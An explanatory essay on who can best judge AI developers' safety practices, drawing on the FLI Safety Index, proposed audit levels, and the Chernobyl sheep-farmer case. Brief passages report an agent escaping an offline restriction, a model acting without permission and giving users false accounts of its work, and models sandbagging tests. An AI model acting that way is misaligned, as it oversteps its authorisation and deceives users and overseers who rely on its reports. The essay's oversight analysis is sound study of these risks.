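# Who should judge AI developers' safety practices: staff, specialists, deployers, users or the public

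## What does it mean to judge a developer's safety practices?

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models and decides when to release them and to whom. Its models can give dangerous advice, help a criminal break into a computer network or leak private information, so the developer tests them, builds protections around them and responds when something goes wrong. These efforts to prevent or limit harm are the developer's safety practices.

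Someone has to decide whether a developer's safety practices are good enough. The developer's own employees do this before a release, and outside specialists sometimes do too, but it is less clear whether they are the best people to do it. Hospitals, banks and schools run services on the developer's models, many people talk to the models every day, and others are affected by them without ever having used a chatbot. Any of these groups might notice things that insiders miss, or weigh them differently, but they might also mistake a friendly tone for a safe product.

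The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has one of the longer lists of safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarks on AI output and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the list falls into six kinds of work: testing, safeguards, security, monitoring, incident response and disclosure.

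Testing happens mostly before release. In a human uplift trial, for example, researchers run a controlled experiment to measure how much a model adds to people's ability to do something harmful. Safeguards are protections in the model or around it. A content filter, for example, screens what users type and what the model produces, and blocks dangerous content. Security measures protect the system, above all the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), from theft and tampering. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a developer might restrict which employees can access them.

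*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers monitor their models in layers after release. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into harmless and suspect) check conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough ones review what the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search the logs for failures that the live checks missed. Incident response is what a developer does once harm has occurred or come close. Part of it is now a legal duty in California, where developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

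Disclosure means telling outsiders about all this. In its Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a major model. The same passage, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, allows the company to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Both are fair reasons for withholding details, but a reader cannot check which one applies.

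### Practices and outputs

Chatbot users see outputs, not the safety practices behind them, and a single output is weak evidence about those practices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter lets through one in every 10,000 requests for dangerous instructions. Someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 99% chance of having them all blocked, and could reasonably conclude that the filter never fails. A developer that handles a million such requests would have about 100 failures in its records, though it would still need to recognise them.

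One bad answer is equally weak evidence that a developer was careless, because no known safeguard catches everything. Some answers are also hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a model asked whether a doctor should prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The model's answer compares the risk of a stroke with the risk of internal bleeding and sounds sensible. Telling whether it is right takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor would need time.

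People who grade practices, on the other hand, can miss problems in the product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the index scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production. A company could have good procedures and still have an unreliable product, at least for a while.

### One chatbot, five judges

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot for questions about their medicines. The hospital pays for access to a developer's model, adds its own instructions and puts its name on the page. At least five groups could have a view on whether the developer's safety practices are adequate.

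The developer's own staff built the model, ran the tests and can look up the results. Specialist reviewers are outside experts or bodies that assess developers. In this case, they might be a government institute that tested the model before release. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses a developer's model in its own service. It sees complaints and perhaps its own chatbot's logs, but not what the developer's other customers experience. The users are the patients who type in questions.

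The affected public is everyone who bears the consequences of a developer's safety practices, whether or not they use the system. It includes a daughter who measures out her father's tablets on the chatbot's advice, and a person who waits longer in the emergency room because the chatbot sends too many people there. If the developer also sells the model outside the hospital and a criminal uses it to attack a power company, the affected public includes the people who lose their electricity because the developer's practices failed to contain that risk.

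The groups overlap. A nurse who consults the chatbot at work is both a user and a member of the deployer's staff, and the developer's engineers are also members of the public who can fall ill.

### Three questions about one filter

Suppose the developer tells the hospital that a content filter checks every message to and from the chatbot and blocks instructions for a fatal overdose. Judging whether this practice is good enough means answering three questions.

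The verification question is whether the developer does what it says. The filter might not cover the version of the model that the hospital uses, or someone might have switched it off to save computing power. An engineer with access to the settings and logs can check. A patient can't find out even by asking for the forbidden instructions, because a refusal could also come from the model's training or from the hospital's instructions to the model.

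Judges can also ask whether a practice reduces the harm it targets. A filter can run without interruption and still fail to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Attackers have got dangerous material out of models by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts across separate conversations, or by writing in a language that was scarce in the training data, although many current models resist most of the known tricks. A tester could send the chatbot a few thousand disguised requests and count how many succeed. That would measure how well the filter blocks messages, but not how many overdoses it prevents, because a person in crisis might find the information somewhere else or might be put off by the delay.

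The acceptability question is whether the risk that remains after all the safety practices are in place is worth bearing, and for whom. Suppose the test shows that the filter stops 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, but also turns away some carers who only want to know the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. The hospital's managers might accept that. The parents of a depressed teenager might not, and a patient in chronic pain might object that the filter is already too strict. More testing would make these figures more precise, but people would still have to decide how to weigh one person's safety against another's access to information.

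So for this one filter the answers could be "yes", "mostly" and "it depends on whom you ask". Other practices give other combinations. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In their view, the practice exists but doesn't work as it should. The institute's index also shows how easily these questions get mixed up. Its reviewers set their own weights for the indicators within each domain and gave letter grades, but the institute could not independently verify what companies reported and had to assume official reports were truthful. A company's C+ is therefore partly a judgment of effectiveness and acceptability, based on much information that was not independently verified.

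### What buyers can find out for themselves

In *Advertising as Information*, the economist Nelson (1974) restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying, and experience qualities, which a buyer can determine only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. If a customer dislikes the tuna, their main control over the seller is not buying it again.

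*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a car's owner can tell that the fault has gone, but not whether the garage replaced an engine that only needed adjusting or charged for work it never did.

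An AI service has all three kinds of quality. Price is a search quality, because the hospital can read it before signing. Tone and speed are experience qualities, which the hospital can judge after a week of use.

Everyday reliability is harder to classify. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks it is fairly transparent for consumer products, because public reviewers document faults and anyone can look up benchmarks of how often models make things up. He works for a company that insures AI systems, which might be expected to stress what buyers cannot see, so the concession carries some weight. He makes exceptions for data collection and for chatbots that slowly reinforce a user's delusions, and he thinks business customers are much less able than consumers to foresee the effects of wide deployment. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*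 (2026), which simulates a market where poor AI systems sell at the same price as good ones, assumes that users often can't tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it. Both can be right if reliability mostly becomes clear in use. Even then, it becomes clear only to people who can recognise a wrong answer, so the warfarin advice is close to a credence good for the patient but nearer to an experience good for the hospital's pharmacist.

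Resistance to misuse and the security of the weights are credence qualities for almost every customer, meaning that customers cannot judge them even after using the product. An honest patient never tries to get around a chatbot's filter, and so does not find out how well it works. Theft of the weights would not change the chatbot's answers, so the patient would not notice it. Even the seven experts on the index could not grade the protection of weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

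Customers are less likely to notice inadequate safety work than inadequate car repair. A garage that does too little leaves the customer with a car that still doesn't run, so the customer at least finds out about that kind of failure. When a developer does too little to prevent misuse, the harm may fall on strangers while the hospital's chatbot keeps working. The hospital then sees no reason to stop buying, so the developer doesn't face the threat of lost sales that keeps the tuna company honest.

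Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows what a worn part looks like can also tell whether the replacement was necessary. An audit, in which a qualified outsider examines a developer's systems and records, can serve a similar purpose, but it is also most useful to someone who can interpret the evidence.

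### Why the choice of judge matters

Four properties decide how far to trust a judge on a given question. Access is what the judge can see, and skill is the ability to interpret it. Incentives are what the judge stands to gain or lose from the verdict, and exposure is how much of the harm would fall on the judge if the verdict were wrong. In the hospital case they come out roughly like this:

| Judge | Access | Skill | Incentives | Exposure |
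|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Settings, logs and test results | Strong on the model, weaker on patient care | Pay and careers depend on the product | Little, beyond job and reputation |
| Specialist reviewer | Published documents, plus whatever the developer opens up | Strong on testing, uneven on medicine | Depends on funders and mission | Little |
| Hospital (deployer) | Its own service and complaints | Strong on medicine, uneven on AI | Wants a working service and no blame for buying it | Lawsuits and lost trust |
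| Patient (user) | Their own conversations | Knows their own symptoms and needs | Wants help, quickly and kindly | Direct |
| Affected public | News and published documents | Very mixed | Usually nothing to gain from the sale | Direct, often without having chosen it |

No row is strong throughout. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see all the signs of harm, because the signs are scattered across developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on a model. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those people could include a company's own engineers, so the figure is evidence of gaps in automated monitoring but little evidence of how many of those gaps customers filled.

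Experts can treat customers differently when the customers know the subject too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in willingness to have surgery, so overtreatment may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect this pattern if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to patients who can question the advice.

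Incentives matter for outsiders as well as for employees. The index's survey asks companies about their financial and governance ties to the external evaluators who test their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute behind the index has itself long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. This leaning doesn't make the grades wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence behind them.

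Exposure differs from the others because being at risk from a filter's failure doesn't teach anyone how the filter works. It is most clearly relevant to the question of acceptability, where some argue that the people who would suffer the harm have a right to a say. But people who are exposed can also supply facts. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some harms are so diffuse that neither developers nor deployers may be able to detect them. When they can't, others learn of the harm only if the people affected report it.

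## How well do a developer's own staff and specialist reviewers judge?

Of the five groups, the developer's staff have by far the best access. They can study models that no customer uses, switch off the safeguards to see what a model does without them, and read the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a release. A hospital that deploys one of the developer's models sees only one version of it, with the safeguards on.

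Customers can't notice some safety problems because they involve models no customer is using, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) was in training on 20 September when it got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It reported the incident on 25 September.

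### A release that internal tests stopped

Three days after that report, OpenAI said it had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and meeting the bar in those two areas.

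Users would have had trouble finding this fault because most people learn what an agent did from its own summary, which is no help if the summary is false. A tester who has the logs can check the summary against them.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. The tests therefore stopped one release, but the company may still sell a later version of the model once its behavior improves.

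The case is good evidence that internal tests can find a serious fault and that a company will sometimes act on it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The account comes from OpenAI, which also sets the standard its models must meet. A bad release would have hurt OpenAI more than usual, because a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to restrain the company. At a calmer time, OpenAI might have given the same finding less weight. In 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts.

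Staff who find a fault may also lack the power to stop a release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

### A company that loosened its own standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

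Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It said it gave up the pause mainly because of rivals. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*), and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for.

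*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post whose author writes about Anthropic as "we", also defends the company by pointing out that it could always revise the policy and had warned readers that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company couldn't change its commitments had misread the policy.

Anthropic may be right about what would happen if it paused alone, but its argument only works if its own protections are better than those of the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, some citing competitors. If each company waits for the others to stop, none will. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks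 throughout the industry, although the panel still rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed among the nine companies.

Anthropic justified the change mostly by citing competition, not new evidence that its models were safer than it had thought. The change was therefore an answer to the acceptability question of how much risk is worth bearing when others are racing. Staff know the models better than anyone, but this knowledge settles only part of that question. A company that writes its own standard can also keep rewriting it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, though a revision doesn't necessarily loosen the standard.

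### What staff say in public

Employees who think their company is taking too much risk could warn everyone else. In July 2026 a large group of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

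Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who signed the letter, so it was not a revolt by worried engineers against their managers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore evidence that many staff and their managers agree that no company can realistically slow down alone. Outsiders can learn little from it about what staff think of their own employer's tests and safeguards.

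An earlier letter came closer to dissent. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Silence from people who have signed such agreements doesn't show that they are satisfied.

Whistleblower policies are supposed to solve this problem, but the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report and check that its whistleblowing system worked. Reviewers also thought the track records of several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not match their policies.

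### What public information cannot show

Specialist reviewers could make up for some of this if they have enough access to information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal. Auditors would get deep, secure access to non-public information and check whether the company's safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, so their case for auditing deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's case for its own practices.

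Their starting point is that published documents leave out much of what a judge needs. If a company reports that its model passed a test for dangerous knowledge of biology, a reader usually can't tell exactly how the company ran the test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld worse results. Publishing everything would be a poor solution, because details of how a safeguard works can help people defeat it.

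Brundage and colleagues expect this gap to grow. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them. Models may also get better at deliberately underperforming in tests, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They usually assessed a model at a single point in time, and the company could change it afterwards without having them reassess it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar gaps in 2026. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

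### What auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to propose this, as the hospital's chatbot illustrates.

An auditor who correctly finds the chatbot safe makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error if they then draw a conclusion about the whole company. The developer might be running a riskier model, with more freedom to act, for its own researchers. It might relax the chatbot's filter a week later. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat might help with it once someone connects the model to other software and spreads the request over many steps. The developer might also protect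 the chatbot well but leave the weights where a thief could copy them.

To avoid them, auditors would study the developer's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance (who decides what, and whether the developer follows its own rules). They would inspect the hardware because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If the developer's records don't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model that it hasn't disclosed.

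How much confidence an audit gives depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. One proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The proposal stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
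| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
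| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought companies could achieve AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 after some months of preparation. AAL-3 looked very difficult to them, and they thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

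An audit's assurance level affects which questions it can answer. An AAL-1 auditor could gather evidence of effectiveness by testing the hospital's overdose filter with disguised requests, but would largely have to trust the company that the hospital uses the same version. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers get, repeat some of the company's own tests, and look for records showing that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-1 audits are the easiest to buy, but they are weakest on verification, where outsiders most need help.

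Some evidence suggests that outside review improves safety. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and later reviewed the Hugging Face breach, examined Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. These cases show that outsiders can find problems that staff missed or had not yet fixed, but they don't show how much harm audits prevent. For that, Brundage and colleagues rely on evidence from other industries. For example, they blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting Boeing certify too much of its own work.

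### Grading companies from the outside

Some reviewers avoid the problem of getting access by working mostly from public information. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, groups its indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

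The graders include professors of machine learning, specialists in AI governance and the founder of a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute gave them files of evidence on each company, and they graded the domains that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards, so in principle every company could have got an A. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

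| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
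| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may not have raised their grades by much, because companies with more safety work to report have more reason to answer. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

In the two middle columns, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. The current harms grade relies heavily on safety tests that outsiders can run on the product. For risk assessment, graders need evidence of what the company itself tested and which outsiders it let check. These companies may do little testing, or they may test and not publish the results. The institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

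Dropping the information-sharing domain would not solve this. A rough recalculation from the other five letter grades leaves the top four companies in the same order, but disclosure affects those grades too. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral scored badly on safety frameworks because none of them had published one.

Reviewers can reasonably give a lower grade to a company that won't show its safety tests, since outsiders have no reason to trust tests they can't see. But that grade measures how much outsiders have been able to confirm rather than how safe the company is. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might want to know both.

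NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports a different complaint from Mistral, which said that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The complaint seems fair for practices such as filters on the developer's own servers, which don't cover a downloaded model. It's less convincing for practices such as publishing a safety framework and protecting whistleblowers, which a company with open models can still do.

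The grades are incomplete even where outsiders can test the product. One reviewer said the current-harms domain did not fully represent current harm, and the institute agrees that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the problem. For example, benchmarks don't measure the erosion of users' independent thinking, and a company can score well on them while facing lawsuits over its users' deaths.

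### Can reviewers be independent?

An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to see a model has a reason not to upset the developer, and being paid by the developer strengthens that reason. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of those companies' external testers. Financial auditing has had the same problem for decades, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

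They propose that pay should never depend on the result, that auditors should disclose financial ties, and that no single client should provide too much of an auditor's income, a limit other professions often set at 10% or 15% of annual fees. They recognise that, with so few leading AI developers, an auditor who specialises in them could easily exceed such a limit, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

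They suggest that auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access to something without a good reason. Companies with real secrets could let auditors work on site or on monitored devices, much as they already do when a possible buyer inspects their books. This is reasonable once an audit has begun, but it doesn't help when a company declines to be audited, which it can do as long as participation is voluntary. The index's graders don't need the companies' permission, but they see much less than auditors do.

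The pool of qualified reviewers is also small, and many experts in advanced AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Recent employees could work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. These arrangements give up some independence to gain skill, which may be necessary while so few people understand the systems well.

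Some of the same people worked on several of these reports. Robert Trager co-wrote the auditing paper and graded companies for the index, and at least five of his co-authors on the paper, including Patricia Paskov and Charlotte Stix, also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This doesn't make any of them biased, but agreement between two expert reports is weaker evidence when some of the same people worked on both.

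Companies also write many of the standards themselves. If auditors check a developer against its own policy, the developer can pass by weakening the policy. Anthropic, for example, dropped one of its promises in February 2026, so an auditor who asked only whether it was keeping its promises would no longer have checked that one. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add laws, international standards and criteria written by experts, and let auditors choose their own tests. They admit that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for advanced AI.

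Independent standards still involve choices about what to assess and how much weight to give it. The auditing paper leaves out gradual social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, although it doesn't object to others auditing for them. The index gives existential safety the same weight as current harms. Both choices are defensible, but technical expertise alone can't show that they are right.

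### What developers have to do

Laws on advanced AI have begun to set some of the standards. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders three American state laws as reference points, all either in force or due to take effect: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Brundage and colleagues checked the first two against their four kinds of risk and found that the laws cover information security fully and misuse and unintended behaviour in part, but leave out harms such as emotional dependence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the first three fully and the last in part. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the California and New York laws could therefore miss a chatbot that slowly deepens a user's delusions.

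Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company might come close to AAL-3, but only if they had the authority to examine anything and were paid by someone other than the company.

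On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). A company that chose a lenient auditor, or never appointed one, would face no legal penalty under the accord.

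## Why should anyone outside these circles have a say?

Staff, auditors and expert graders can judge a developer's safety practices because they have access to its systems or training in how to assess them. Most patients, their families and people who have never used a chatbot have neither. Two arguments support giving them a say anyway, one based on what they know and the other on what could happen to them. These are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and reject the other.

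### What people in a situation know

The knowledge argument goes like this:

1. People who live or work in a situation know things about it that outside experts don't.
2. Experts who lack this knowledge are more likely to misjudge whether a safety measure will work there.
3. So whoever judges the measure should draw on what those people know.

The best-known evidence comes from sheep farmers in Cumbria, a county in northern England. After the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium on their open hill pastures. Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers about what happened next for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

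Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in some areas. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but at the end of that time the government extended it indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms came under restrictions. In Cumbria, the number of restricted farms fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his paper.

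The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. They therefore expected the lambs to eat only one round of contaminated grass. But the fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots drew it back into the grass and the lambs ate it again. The scientists took about two years to find this out.

The farmers didn't spot this mistake, but they knew about sheep and grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but the farmers knew that valley grass was so scarce that the extra animals would strip it within days and harm the next year's breeding. One official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

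The farmers also predicted that an experiment would fail. Scientists wanted to know whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination, so they spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep in each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the fells would become less healthy if fenced in, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

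This is the clearest support for the second premise, because the scientists were testing a safety measure and the flaw had nothing to do with chemistry. Tests of a hospital chatbot could go wrong in a similar way. A tester might assume that patients type their own questions and read the whole answer, while a nurse on the ward might know that many of them stop reading after the first line and ask a grandchild to type for them.

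Outsiders can also notice that an expert hasn't answered a question. The agriculture ministry said there had been no significant contamination before Chernobyl, so the farmers asked for earlier measurements from the fell tops. The ministry referred them to a document with only later data, and then to earlier data from the coastal lowlands. The farmers didn't need to understand radioactivity to see that neither was what they had asked for.

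The farmers were less reliable about where the caesium came from. Many blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl, because it was about two to one in Chernobyl's fresh fuel and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. Both the farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything and the scientists who cleared it completely were therefore wrong. When Wynne asked the farmers for their reasons, many talked about the secrecy after the fire. That secrecy was a good reason to distrust official assurances, but it didn't show where the caesium came from.

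Wynne relied heavily on interviews with farmers who already knew that the official predictions had failed. People may remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't, so the interviews don't show how often the farmers' advice was right. But something similar happened in the same county 15 years later. In *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, an interviewee describes officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that weren't there. The officials were searching in May with figures from a June two years earlier, when there would have been many more animals. Another interviewee said that when the army arrived, it wanted someone who knew the local farms.

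### Experience counts within its domain

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, agree that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but they don't think this is a reason to listen to the public. They see the farmers not as laypeople but as a small group of experts without certificates, whose knowledge was as specialised as the scientists'. In their view, experience counts as expertise only when it is relevant to the problem. A lifetime of hill farming doesn't qualify anyone to judge the design of a reactor, and a Londoner who eats lamb has no special knowledge of farming or reactors.

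Collins and Evans think that a scientist outside their own specialism should count as an ordinary citizen. An engineer who built a hospital chatbot's filter would therefore be a layperson on how people with dementia take their tablets.

Collins and Evans also explain why good knowledge can go unused. The farmers had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, enough to add something to a field. They lacked interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field with the people who work in it, and the scientists made little effort to learn about farming. Only one side needs to learn the other's language, or a go-between can translate. In San Francisco, AIDS activists gained entry to scientific discussions of treatment only after they learned the language of the science.

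A train crash staged in July 1984 shows what spectators can miss when they lack the relevant expertise. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask used for transporting spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman said on television that if this didn't convince people, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and no wheels on the flask's wagon. The rails could have pierced the flask, and the wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

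In December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. Viewers saw the plane burn and concluded that the fuel had failed. But the crash was more severe than planned, and experts thought that some passengers could have escaped. The public saw both tests clearly but still couldn't tell what they meant. Viewers of a demonstration in which a chatbot refuses a dangerous request would have the same problem.

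Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans shared important misconceptions about his work, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise or about people's concerns and meanings. In his original study, for example, the farmers judged the scientists partly by their record, their willingness to admit mistakes and who employed them, none of which requires knowledge of caesium. Collins and Evans accept that people can make such judgements, an ability they call discrimination. Both sides therefore allow that ordinary people can judge whether an institution deserves trust, though this is easier to do well after years of living next to it.

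Others doubt that local people have much useful knowledge. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book apparently modelled on Wynne's study, says that local people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The farmers could still have been right about sheep, but this makes it harder to generalise from them to everybody.

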